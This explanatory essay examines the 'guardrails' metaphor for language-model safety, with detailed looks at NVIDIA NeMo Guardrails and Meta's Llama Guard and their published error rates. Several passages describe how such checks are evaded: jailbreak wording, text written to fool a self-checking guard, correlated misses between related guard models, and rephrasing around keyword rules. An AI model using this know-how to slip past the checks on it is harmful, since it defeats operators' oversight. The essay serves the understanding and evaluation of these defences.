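# The "guardrails" metaphor and the selling of safety as an outer layer around language models

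## What the word "guardrail" says about a language model

In artificial intelligence, guardrails are measures that keep a system's behaviour within limits its makers or operators have chosen. The word usually means filters that screen the messages going into and out of a chatbot, but used more loosely it also covers the chatbot's training, company rules and even law. NVIDIA, Meta, Amazon and many smaller firms offer products under the name or a variant of it. The name comes from the barrier at the side of a road, and it suggests a model driving down the middle with something solid at the edge. Whether that picture fits depends on what is inside these systems.

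### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. After this stage, called pretraining, the model is still a poor assistant. It may well answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the writing it learned from.

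So the developer trains the model further. *AI Ethics by Design* (Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu, 2024) describes the two standard methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with the outputs the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs that receive scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Part of this work is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Refusal training changes the same parameters, the numbers inside the model, that produce every other answer, and it adds no separate component.

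The company that deploys the model then adds software and instructions around it. Suppose a bank opens a chatbot on its website. A customer's message goes first to a wrapper, software that handles every message going in and coming out. The wrapper may send the message to a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as allowed and blocked. (A classifier that is itself a language model, trained for this job, is called a guard model.) If the message passes, the wrapper sends it to the model, preceded by the bank's system prompt, a standing instruction such as "answer only questions about our accounts". A second classifier may check the model's answer before the wrapper delivers it, replaces it with a notice, or has the model generate another.

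Many classifiers return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which blocking starts. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer on IBM's website, describes a filter for hate speech, abuse and profanity that scans inputs and outputs sentence by sentence. Lowering the threshold makes the filter miss fewer harmful messages but block more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Some people also attack the system on purpose with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get it to produce what its makers meant the safeguards to block.

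### How the word reached software

Dictionary.com dates *guardrail* to 1825–35, while Merriam-Webster puts its first known use at 1860. Literally, it means a railing beside a staircase or road or, on British railways, a short extra rail inside the main one that helps keep a train's wheels on the track.

American political writers were using "guardrails" figuratively by March 1993. Hennessey (2023), in *No Guardrails*, recalls a Wall Street Journal editorial of that month by Daniel Henninger, whose headline the paper's opinion staff still use as shorthand for the decay of social norms. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt gave the metaphor a more exact meaning in *How Democracies Die* (2018). They use it for two unwritten norms, that politicians accept their rivals as legitimate and that they refrain from using their legal powers to the full. An essay in The New Republic credits these norms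 with protecting American democracy for most of the twentieth century. By the 2024 campaign, "guardrails" was a favourite word of Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Why I'm not worried about Trump without guardrails* (2024). The New York Times columnist Carlos Lozada (2026), in *Guardrails Won't Deter Trump. But You Might*, ranks it as the most overused metaphor of the second Trump presidency.

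Political guardrails of this kind fit the road metaphor poorly, because forbearance is a habit of the driver rather than something that can be installed at the roadside.

In cloud computing, the word moved in the opposite direction, towards hard rules. When Amazon's cloud division announced Control Tower, a service for managing many customer accounts at once, AWS (2018) promised "mandatory, curated guardrails" and gave two examples. One stops an account from creating a gateway to the internet, and the other ensures that users can create only encrypted storage objects. AWS (2021) later described "out-of-the-box" guardrails, some preventive and some detective. A detective guardrail might check whether the public can write to a storage folder. A program can look up a yes-or-no answer for each of these rules. AWS is now replacing "guardrail" with "control" for this product, and treats the terms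 as synonyms. Amazon uses "guardrail" for its language-model filters, Bedrock Guardrails.

Journalists were applying the word "guardrail" to generative AI before ChatGPT came out. An online dictionary's definition of the word quotes the columnist Kevin Roose, on 21 October 2022, on worries about releasing open-source models "without guardrails". By 15 March 2023 the programmer Shreya Rajpal had released an early version of a package, *ShreyaR/guardrails* (2023), under the slogan "Adding guardrails to large language models". A developer who needed the model's answer in a particular format, such as with a number or a date in a set place, could write a specification, and the package would check each answer against it and prompt the model again if the answer failed. The package had little to do with dangerous content. In an interview for Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM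 outputs* in May 2023, Rajpal said the idea came from applications she had been building at the end of 2022, which worked well much of the time and badly the rest. Her only means of control was the prompt, where she could put instructions in capitals and add exclamation marks.

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails in the same year. In its launch post, *Right on Track*, a partner praises the product for putting "safe boundaries around" applications. The title is a railway pun, and Rajpal's specification files end in ".rail", so the metaphor also draws on railways. By September Guardrails AI (2023), the company behind Rajpal's package, was describing its product as a "firewall-like bounding box", adding two more metaphors to the one in its name. A year later Šekrst and colleagues, all affiliated with the vendor Preamble, treated "guardrail" as the recently popularised name for technology that filters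 a model's inputs and outputs.

### One word, two senses

In the narrow sense, a guardrail is a control that runs alongside a deployed model and checks, blocks or redirects its inputs, outputs or actions. Researchers often use the word this way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines guardrails as mechanisms that verify an AI's outputs before they can affect the world, and treats them as a second layer on top of whatever safety the developer has built into the model. *ThinkGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model that learns from written critiques, calls guard models "external safety layers".

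In the broad sense, a guardrail is any measure meant to keep an AI system safe. IBM's explainer, by Krantz and Jonker, for example, lists four types. Data guardrails involve cleaning and checking training data. Model guardrails include fine-tuning, validation and continuous monitoring. Application guardrails block or check content in a particular product, and infrastructure guardrails include access controls, encryption and logging. Above these, Krantz and Jonker place governance, meaning the company's committees and policies, as a "zeroth" guardrail. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) uses the term just as broadly, for technical, procedural and ethical boundaries that start when a company sets its objectives and continue after release.

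Only the application guardrails on IBM's list look much like a barrier beside a moving car. The list also includes cleaning the training data, which happens before the model exists, and fine-tuning, which is closer to building the model than to putting a barrier beside it. Yet the same explainer compares guardrails to highway barriers, which "don't slow the car down", and later lists as a difficulty that real-time filtering can slow AI workflows.

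The ambiguity matters commercially, because a company that announces a model "with guardrails" may have trained the model to refuse, put a classifier in front of it, written a policy document, or done all of these. News reports rarely make clear which. Merriam-Webster illustrates its entry with a June 2026 sentence from NBC News, which reported that Anthropic released its model Fable 5 with a strict set of guardrails that stop it from answering a range of questions about cybersecurity or biology. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the model itself refuses or another program intervenes first.

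### What the road carries over

*Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, is the standard account of how such comparisons work. They hold that a metaphor lets people understand one thing in terms of another, usually more familiar, thing by carrying over a whole set of related features. People who speak of argument as war talk of attacking positions and defending claims, and they may come to treat the other party as an opponent. Only some features carry over. In another of their examples, people speak of theories as buildings, with foundations that can collapse, but don't ordinarily give them staircases. A metaphor also draws attention to some aspects of a thing and away from others. Whether this changes people's decisions is a separate question, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

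The important features of the metaphor are those a buyer could apply to AI guardrails without noticing. Six follow quite directly from the physical object.

| Implication | The barrier on the road | The matching expectation about a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the edge | It stands beside the lane and touches only a car that leaves the lane | Safety measures act on extreme requests and leave ordinary ones alone |
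| A neutral model inside | The car drives the same whether or not there is a rail | The model is a plain tool, and safety comes from elsewhere |
| Known strength | Engineers crash-test the design with vehicles of set weights, speeds and angles | The vendor knows what the guardrail will stop |
| Visible failure | An impact leaves a dent or a gap | The operator will notice when something has got through |
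| Protection without care by the user | It catches the sleepy driver as well as the alert one | People using the system needn't think about safety |
| Separability | A road agency buys it, bolts it down and can remove it without touching any car | A customer can add safety to any model as a product |

Some of this is true of guardrails in the narrow sense. Latent Space introduced Rajpal's guard as "a wrapper for the API call", meaning it surrounds the request a developer's program sends to a model, and Rajpal said it would work with anything that takes in text and gives text back. The guard is literally separate from the model, so a customer can add it or leave it off.

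The idea that the model is neutral is harder to defend. Before a commercial chatbot reaches customers, its developer trains it to follow instructions, prefer some answers to others and refuse certain requests. Šekrst and colleagues say that fine-tuning already introduces an "ethical bias", since it encourages some behaviour and discourages other behaviour as the developer chooses. If that training is good, much of the system's safety comes from the model itself, the car in the metaphor, and far less depends on the guardrail than if the training is bad.

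A highway barrier's strength is easier to test than a software guardrail's. A crash test is informative because cars don't adapt to the barrier, a few numbers describe the impact, and next year's impacts will resemble this year's. Jailbreakers, however, look for wording that the last test left out, and no short list of numbers describes the possible wordings. Lozada writes of constitutional limits that nobody knows how strong the railing is until something smashes into it, which is truer of a classifier than of a highway barrier. A classifier's failure may also go unnoticed unless somebody reviews the traffic, because the classifier passed the message as acceptable and the log records an ordinary exchange.

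Lozada's main complaint is that the word "guardrail" implies that some wise person has already inspected the road and everyone else can sit back and watch. He has voters in mind, but the same worry applies to a bank that buys a filter and then stops reading what its chatbot tells customers.

### Softky's barrier

Safety engineers at York object to the word for their own reasons, but the bluntest criticism comes from William Softky, a technologist who has worked with neural-network equations since 1985. His Fair Observer article starts with a real guardrail, newly installed on California's Highway 1 after a year of construction, at a curve facing his house where many drivers had gone over the cliff. The rail is strong when a car hits it and otherwise does not affect how the car works. Softky explains that rail and car are both solid, so they affect each other only when they touch. He calls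 this contact "strictly digital", meaning that it is either on or off.

He argues that a rigid barrier does not suit a neural network, which combines millions of continuously varying numbers and is useful because it flows across boundaries between languages and disciplines. He compares it to water, which goes around a rail. A suitable barrier would have to be soft too, so it would make disaster less likely without preventing it, and it would dilute the answers. Companies may call their added rules guardrails, but "either they won't work, or the AI won't work."

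Some of Softky's technical description is loose. He identifies today's systems with the networks that the physicist John Hopfield devised in the 1980s, but current language models use a later design, the transformer. This barely affects his argument, since a transformer also computes with continuous quantities. His placement of the barrier is a more serious problem.

As long as the operator runs the model behind a wrapper, every answer has to pass through it, so an answer can't get around the wrapper the way water gets around the end of a rail. The answer also reaches the wrapper as a string of separate symbols, because the model, however smooth its internal arithmetic, ends each step by choosing one item from a fixed list of words and word fragments. A program can inspect that string as strictly as it inspects a password. If the bank's rule is that no answer may contain a sixteen-digit number,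 a few lines of code will enforce the rule every time.

Rules of that kind can cover a fair amount in some settings, according to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which deals with AI agents, systems that take actions as well as write text. Most benchmarks for such agents don't state requirements precisely enough for a program to verify. Where they do, simple symbolic rules can enforce many of the requirements, removing a large class of violations without making the agents less useful. This is very close to what Softky considers impossible, a hard edge around a neural system that still works normally. But the paper acknowledges that other requirements still depend on a model's judgement.

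Softky's own example falls on the wrong side of that line. After reports of suicides among chatbot users, he writes, OpenAI added a feature that shuts down a chat when the word "suicide" appears, and there are ways around it. As he describes it, the rule is perfectly digital. It fails because people can talk about killing themselves without using the word, and it would also cut off somebody asking how to help a friend. To do better, a system has to judge what a message means, and the usual tool for that is a classifier with a score and a threshold. The classifier is itself a neural network, so the guard has the same softness he describes. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared products from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Guardrails AI and their own employer, Enkrypt AI, and found that stronger security often reduces usability. Softky objects, "Tradeoffs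 aren't what guardrails are supposed to do", which seems right as a comment on the word.

His argument has most force against barriers inside the network. Refusal training doesn't add a separate barrier that blocks requests. The parameters that produce refusals also produce helpful answers, so changing one behaviour can change the other. Even here, "pick one" is too strong. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes guardrails that work on learned numerical representations and steer an agent back to safe behaviour, where an ordinary filter would flag and block the output. In simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks, they beat flag-and-block filters on both safety and task performance, without retraining the agent. But training these guardrails requires a simulator that can reliably identify unsafe outcomes, and no such simulator exists for many kinds of task.

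Softky also gives a deeper reason, that AI systems can't earn trust because they never get the continuous feedback a toddler gets from gravity while learning to balance. That may be true, but a model being untrustworthy is a reason to check its outputs and doesn't show that the checks fail.

Softky thinks a guardrail should "just work", so a measure that only makes disaster less likely doesn't count as one. No vendor can meet that standard in general. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a proof that rules out any general promise of perfect enforcement, though a guard can enforce particular policies exactly. The proof doesn't show how often real guardrails err, which a buyer can learn only by measuring particular products.

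## NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails: rules written around a model

NVIDIA is best known for the chips used to train and run AI models, and it also publishes software for building products with those models. It released NeMo Guardrails as open-source code on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). The toolkit wraps around a model and can filter single messages. It also lets a developer write rules for the course of a whole conversation.

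### Launch claims and documented limits

NVIDIA announced the toolkit under the heading "Powerful Models, Strong Rails" and listed three kinds of boundary. Topical guardrails keep an application off unwanted subjects, so that a customer service assistant doesn't answer questions about the weather. Safety guardrails "ensure apps respond with accurate, appropriate information". Security guardrails let an application connect only to outside software known to be safe. NVIDIA said that virtually every software developer could use the toolkit without machine learning expertise, and that a new rule would take a few lines of code.

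In a technical post for developers, NVIDIA defined guardrails as programmable constraints or rules that sit between a user and a language model, and compared them to "guardrails on a highway that define the width of a road". The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) repeats the definition almost word for word but omits the highway comparison.

Even then, NVIDIA hedged by calling good guardrails "a hard problem" that would need a lot more research and presenting the toolkit as a complement to safety training. In the technical post, it first claimed that safety guardrails "ensure" that conversations don't result in misinformation or toxic responses, but two sentences later made the much weaker claim that they "can help detect" such things.

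Customers have made stronger claims for NeMo Guardrails than NVIDIA has. In January 2025 NVIDIA added three small guard models, for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection, and published endorsements with the announcement. An executive at Lowe's, the home improvement chain, said that with NeMo Guardrails "we ensure AI-generated responses are safe, secure and reliable". One at Cerence AI, which makes in-car assistants, spoke of "hallucination-free responses". On its 2026 product page, NVIDIA describes guardrails that "keep agentic AI applications safe, reliable, and aligned".

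NVIDIA is far more careful in the documentation for the same software. Its *AI Runtime Security FAQ* states, "No single rail guarantees protection against every adversarial prompt." The FAQ gives no general error rates, because they depend on each customer's set-up. If the service behind a check stops responding, some integrations may block the message and others may let it through, and the developer has to find out which will happen. On the project's code page, NVIDIA warns that the built-in guardrails "may or may not be suitable" for a given product and calls safety evaluation "still an open research question".

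A developer may need only a few lines of code to write a rule, but testing whether it works takes much more effort. NVIDIA tells developers to collect examples of messages the system should allow and messages it should block, run attack tests, and repeat the tests before releasing a change to the model, the prompts or the rules. A buyer who expects the guardrail to work without attention, like one beside a road, will not learn about this work from the slogan on the product page.

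### One message to the bank

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit's original design, and NVIDIA's later documentation covers the stages added since. Suppose a customer writes to the bank's chatbot, "I've lost my card, can you send a new one to my mother's address?"

The message goes first to the input rails ("rail" is NVIDIA's short form of "guardrail"), which can reject or change it, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. If the customer has typed her old card number, a rail can mask it before it reaches the model. Another input rail may look for jailbreaks. In the original version, this rail pastes her message into a prompt and uses a language model to judge, roughly, whether the instruction would make a language model break its moderation policies. The model answers yes or no, and her message passes.

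The dialogue stage comes next. It relies on Colang, a language NVIDIA designed for describing conversations, which looks like a mixture of English and Python. The bank's developer has used it to define canonical forms, which are short paraphrases of what a customer might want. For the form "report lost card", for example, the developer has listed sample sentences such as "my card is gone" and "I think someone took my card". The toolkit stores the samples in a database that can find the ones closest in meaning to a new message.

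For the lost card, the toolkit retrieves the five closest samples, puts them into a prompt along with the conversation so far, and has the language model write the canonical form of the new message. The samples guide the model towards "report lost card", but it could also write "change delivery address" or a form the developer never defined.

The toolkit then checks whether the form matches a flow, which is a sequence of steps the developer has written in Colang. If it does, the toolkit follows those steps, cancelling the old card, ordering a replacement and telling the customer. If no flow matches, the toolkit finds similar flows and prompts the language model to generate a next step based on them, so the developer's rules bind the conversation only when the developer foresaw the request.

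The flow may need a passage from the bank's documents, such as the one that lists the fee for a replacement card. A retrieval rail can discard that passage or mask private details in it. When the flow calls the bank's card system, an execution rail can check the call's input and output. The current version also has tool rails, which check calls that the model itself proposes.

Finally, the toolkit uses a reply the developer wrote in advance or prompts the model to write one, and output rails check it. One of these rails may prompt a model to check whether the bank's document supports the stated fee. With every option on, the system could prompt a language model six times for this one message: the input check, the canonical form, the next step, the reply, the fact check and the output check. Rebedea and colleagues say the three dialogue steps alone cost about three times as much as an ordinary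 reply and take about three times as long.

Chatbots often display an answer while the model is still writing it. According to NVIDIA's FAQ, developers can also set whether the toolkit checks each chunk of text before or after sending it to the customer. Sending first is faster, but the customer may read part of an answer before a rail blocks the rest.

Very little of this resembles a barrier at the edge of a road. The toolkit handles the ordinary request about the lost card as thoroughly as it would handle an attack, and its flows determine what the chatbot does next. A railway is a better comparison, since a track sets the route for the whole journey. But a train can't lay new track where the line ends, while this system has the model write the missing step.

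The weak point of the flows is the canonical form, which the model guesses. Once the software has the right form, it follows the developer's flow exactly. NVIDIA acknowledges in its *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* that the toolkit may generalise wrongly from the samples, so that guardrails "miss certain examples or trigger unexpectedly". An outside review, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), likewise ties the toolkit's effectiveness closely to how well it finds the nearest samples.

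### Embedded and programmable rails

Rebedea and colleagues distinguish two ways of controlling a model. Embedded rails are behaviours that a developer trains into the model, including refusals. The company deploying the model can't easily change them at run time. Programmable rails are rules and checks that a wrapper applies at run time. The bank can write, read and change these without retraining the model.

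Rebedea and colleagues call training a kind of rail, which uses the word in its broad sense and makes clear that the model inside the wrapper isn't neutral. They write that, whenever possible, the toolkit "should not be used as a stand-alone solution, especially for safety-specific rails", and that it should supplement a model that already has good embedded rails. That advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that a customer can make any model safe by adding a product.

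*NeMo Guardrails: A Toolkit for Controllable and Safe LLM Applications with Programmable Rails* describes programmable rails as "independent of the underlying LLM". The software does work with models from several companies, so a bank could switch models and keep its Colang files. But the same files will work better with some models than with others, because a model interprets the messages and often performs the checks. The paper's own tests show that the difference can be large.

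### What NVIDIA has measured

The results in the 2023 paper come from models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence about the design than about current error rates.

To test the flows, Rebedea and colleagues used a collection of banking requests covering 77 intents, such as wanting a new card. They turned each intent into a canonical form with a simple flow and tried 231 messages, at most three for each intent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right form for 77% of the messages and led to the right next step for 83%. With only one stored sample for each form, it produced the right form 50% of the time.

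OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo got only 38% of the forms exactly right. It tended to word them differently from the developer, and when the toolkit accepted forms with a similar meaning, the model's score rose to 73%. Rebedea and colleagues conclude that topical rails can successfully guide conversations. That seems fair for a demonstration with so many fine distinctions, but even the 83% result means that about one message in six gets the wrong next step.

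They tested the moderation rails on 200 prompts. Half were ordinary requests. The other half were harmful prompts, chosen from those rated most harmful in a dataset of people's attempts to get bad answers out of a model.

| Model and moderation rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail | 87% | 3% |
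| text-davinci-003, input and output rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, input and output rails | close to 99% | 2% |

The paper's best evidence for an outer layer is the large improvement the rails made with text-davinci-003. With gpt-3.5-turbo, most of the protection was already there without rails, and adding them raised the result from 93% to about 99%. The prompts all came from an existing collection, so none were written to get around these particular rails.

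The fact-checking rail comes closest to NVIDIA's launch promise of accurate information. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on questions paired with passages and answers, where the passage supported half of the answers and the rest were plausible but unsupported. The rail judged 80% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Another rail looks for invented facts by having the model answer the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. On 20 questions with a false premise, such as that people had established an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico, it raised the share that gpt-3.5-turbo handled acceptably from 65% to 95%. Both rails are useful, but they fall well short of ensuring accuracy, and 20 questions is a very small test.

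NVIDIA now advertises "up to 1.4x improvement in compliance rate" for half a second of delay on its product page, along with "~50% better protection" from five guardrails. The closest published test is in NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*. NVIDIA wrote 215 test conversations for a sample company chatbot and used a language model to judge whether the responses followed the chatbot's policies, a method it recommends combining with human checks. The reported rate of detected policy violations was 75% with no guardrails. It rose to 83% with content moderation, 89.1% when jailbreak detection was added, and 98.9% when topic control was added as well. The average delay rose from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds.

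An increase from 75% to 98.9% is about 1.3-fold, so the advertised figures must come from somewhere else. A 1.5-fold improvement on 75% would exceed 100%. The multiples also obscure how many violations go undetected, which a bank would want to know. On NVIDIA's figures, that number fell from about 25 in 100 to about 1 in 100. This is a more impressive result than "1.4x" suggests, though NVIDIA obtained it on a test it wrote for its own product. The table doesn't show how many harmless requests were blocked. The 75% in the "no guardrails" row came from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with a system prompt, so training and instructions again accounted for most of the 98.9%.

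### When the guard is another prompt

The jailbreak check on the lost-card message was a yes-or-no question to a language model. NVIDIA still offers such checks under the name self-check. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, they depend strongly on how well the model follows the instructions in the checking prompt. The toolkit sends the question to the chatbot's main model unless the developer chooses a different one. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Concepts*, the guide to its production service, also says that self-checking guardrails "use the same LLM as the end-application".

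When the same model answers questions and checks them, both steps share its weaknesses. If the model doesn't recognise a slang term for a drug, it may approve a question about the drug as harmless and also answer it. The toolkit pastes the customer's message into the checking prompt, so a customer can also write text aimed at the checker. An attacker might claim that a supervisor has already approved the request, hoping that the model will then both approve and answer it.

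Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two protections fail on the same input for the same reason. Suppose a bank has two checks, each of which misses 10% of harmful messages, and 1,000 harmful messages arrive. The first check lets 100 through. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the harmful messages get through both. If both checks miss the same messages, the second stops none of the 100, and 10% get through.

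In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term is 10% when the errors are independent and 100% when they coincide completely. It can be lower than 10% if the second check is especially good at catching what the first misses. A vendor can't calculate it from the two separate miss rates, because someone has to run both checks on the same messages and count how often they miss the same ones.

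Much of the appeal of adding layers comes from assuming that they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the probability of disaster is 1 in 100 with one safety technique and 1 in 10 billion with five, provided that their failures are independent. Real checks may not meet that condition.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested language-model judges on 560 actions that an AI agent might propose and that a guard should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, nearly five times as often. Adding the second judge was still useful because it halved the number of misses.

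The same problem occurs in a larger panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

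Neither experiment tested NeMo Guardrails, and the 2023 moderation results show that a self-check can do better than the worst case. The paper appears to have used each model to check itself. If so, the same text-davinci-003 that refused only 24% of harmful prompts when asked to answer them helped the system stop 87% when asked to judge them first. Asking a model a different question can bring out knowledge it didn't use the first time, but can't supply knowledge it doesn't have.

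### A different guard model or fixed code

NVIDIA suggests in its documentation using a purpose-built safety model as the guard when the main model doesn't follow the checking prompt reliably. In a post on combining the toolkit with Meta's Llama Guard, a separate guard model, NVIDIA promised "significantly improved" content moderation compared with the self-check method.

A separate guard model may still be closely related to the chatbot it checks. In NVIDIA's 2025 test, the chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, and the guard models for content safety and topic control were smaller versions of Llama 3.1 that NVIDIA had trained for those jobs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture. The overlap is also greater among more accurate models, so even the best guard model may still make the same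 mistakes as the chatbot. Some of the overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for every model, and Yang could not cleanly separate this cause from the models' shared origins.

The errors of fixed code overlap much less with a language model's. Yang also paired a language-model judge with 174 fixed rules that search the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns. Together they missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates, as if their errors were independent. Nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the checks, though, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

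Code is more dependable at controlling what the system can do than at recognising bad text. NVIDIA's security guidelines tell developers to treat the model as "a web browser under the complete control of the user" and to trust nothing it writes. The service that holds the data should check what the logged-in customer is allowed to do, accept only approved types of request, and keep passwords and keys away from the model.

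A thief who had got into the customer's account could send the same lost-card message. Nothing in the text is harmful, so an input rail would have no basis for blocking it, whichever model the rail used. The bank's card system can refuse to post a card to any address the bank hasn't verified, however the request is worded and whatever the chatbot has promised. But no such rule can detect whether the chatbot explained the replacement fee in a misleading way.

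## Meta's Llama Guard: a separate model sold as part of a system

A bank that doesn't want its chatbot to check its own answers can use a separate guard model built to check them. Meta has offered one called Llama Guard for free since December 2023. It presents Llama Guard as one part of a larger system that developers build around its Llama language models. Llama models are open-weight, which means that people can download the parameters and run the models on their own computers. Developers who do this also run the software around the model, so they can leave Llama Guard out.

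### How Llama Guard judges a conversation

Websites already had automatic filters for their users' comments when Meta built Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues explain in *Llama Guard* (2023) that those filters didn't suit chatbots because they didn't distinguish what a user asks from what a chatbot answers. Each filter also enforced a single policy, and developers could use it only through the vendor's online service, so they couldn't retrain it for their own products.

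Llama Guard is itself a language model, and a developer uses it by sending it a prompt with four parts:

- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's
- a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each
- the conversation
- the format of the verdict, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second

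In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells him to steal one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe and the answer unsafe, under the category of criminal planning.

Llama Guard gives a one-word verdict. As a language model, it also assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and choose a threshold for blocking.

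The list of categories determines what "safe" means. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the rules in the prompt. If a bank deletes the weapons category, the guard should pass a question about making a gun, unless another category covers it. Some of the rules are also debatable. Under the original self-harm rule, even an entirely supportive reply to somebody who mentions wanting to hurt themselves was a violation if it didn't link to health resources.

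### Training and early results

Inan and colleagues trained the first version on a fairly small dataset. They took opening messages from a collection Anthropic had published for harmlessness research and had one of Meta's internal Llama models write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. The researchers used three quarters of the data to fine-tune the smallest Llama 2 model and kept the rest for testing.

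Meta's researchers compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Google's comment filter, Perspective. Their measure combines precision and recall across every threshold for flagging a message. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
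|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows mostly show that Llama Guard was trained on Meta's policy and the other two classifiers were not. ToxicChat is the fairest test because none of the three was trained on it. All three did much worse there, but Llama Guard still came first, a good result for a new method in 2023.

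### Llama Guard 4 and its error rates

Meta has since released three more generations. According to AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety at Meta*, the company adopted a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, for Llama Guard 2 and stressed that the model was a starting point, not a universal solution. Llama Guard 3 accompanied the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, and a later variant, *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, could also judge prompts containing images. Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, handles text and images together. Meta calls it "our latest safeguard model" in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

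The current list has 14 categories, from violent crime to defamation and false information about voting. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes the model and its limits and gives error rates from an in-house test of the guard on chatbots' answers.

| Type of conversation | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
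| One image | 41% | 9% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% |

Suppose the bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers in English and 100 of them are harmful. At these rates, the guard would flag 69 of the harmful answers and miss 31. It would also flag 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 6% of the flagged answers would be harmful. Answers about bank accounts are probably easier to judge than those in Meta's test, so the bank might see far fewer false positives, but it would have to measure this on its own traffic.

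By Meta's published figures, Llama Guard misses 31% of harmful answers in English and more than half of those in other languages, which is more than someone picturing a crash barrier would expect. Meta claims only that the model is "a good baseline for generic use cases". It warns that judging defamation or election claims may require current factual knowledge, for which a developer would need a more complex system. Meta doesn't compare Llama Guard with other companies' guards because they follow different policies. These differences also make it hard for anyone else to test such products against each other.

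The guard also has much in common with the models it protects. Meta made it by cutting down the pretrained version of Llama 4 Scout and training what remained to classify text. A developer who pairs it with the Llama 4 Scout chatbot therefore has two models with the same pretraining, which creates some risk that both will fail for the same reason.

As with NVIDIA's self-check, an attacker can write a message aimed at the guard itself. Meta acknowledges this and refers developers to Prompt Guard, another of its classifiers, which looks for such attacks. Alongside Llama Guard 4, Meta also announced LlamaFirewall, a tool for running several guard models together (post archived by mbgsec, 2025).

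### Meta's advice to developers

Meta tells developers not to use Llama models alone. In the Llama 4 model card, as quoted on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, Meta writes that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and should be part of a system "with additional guardrails as required". In the version in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, it adds that developers "should deploy" tools such as Llama Guard. All of Meta's demonstration programs include these tools by default, so that developers get "system-level safety out-of-the-box", but downloading only the model does not include them.

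Meta's *Llama Protections*, the web page for the whole set of tools, also mixes promise with caution. Meta first describes a "comprehensive" framework that "proactively identifies and mitigates potential risks". Further down, it recommends filtering everything that goes into or comes out of a model, and warns that no single guardrail can prevent all risks. A buyer who read only the opening could mistake the tools for a finished product, but the later note makes clear that the developer still has to choose, combine and adapt them.

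Meta has since moved its main effort from Llama to a newer family of models called Muse, but its advice has hardly changed. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model for AI agents that people can run on their own computers, came out on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for one version of the model, Meta "strongly" recommends deploying it with additional guardrails "as required or appropriate". NVIDIA gives deployers similar advice in its document *Muse Glimmer*.

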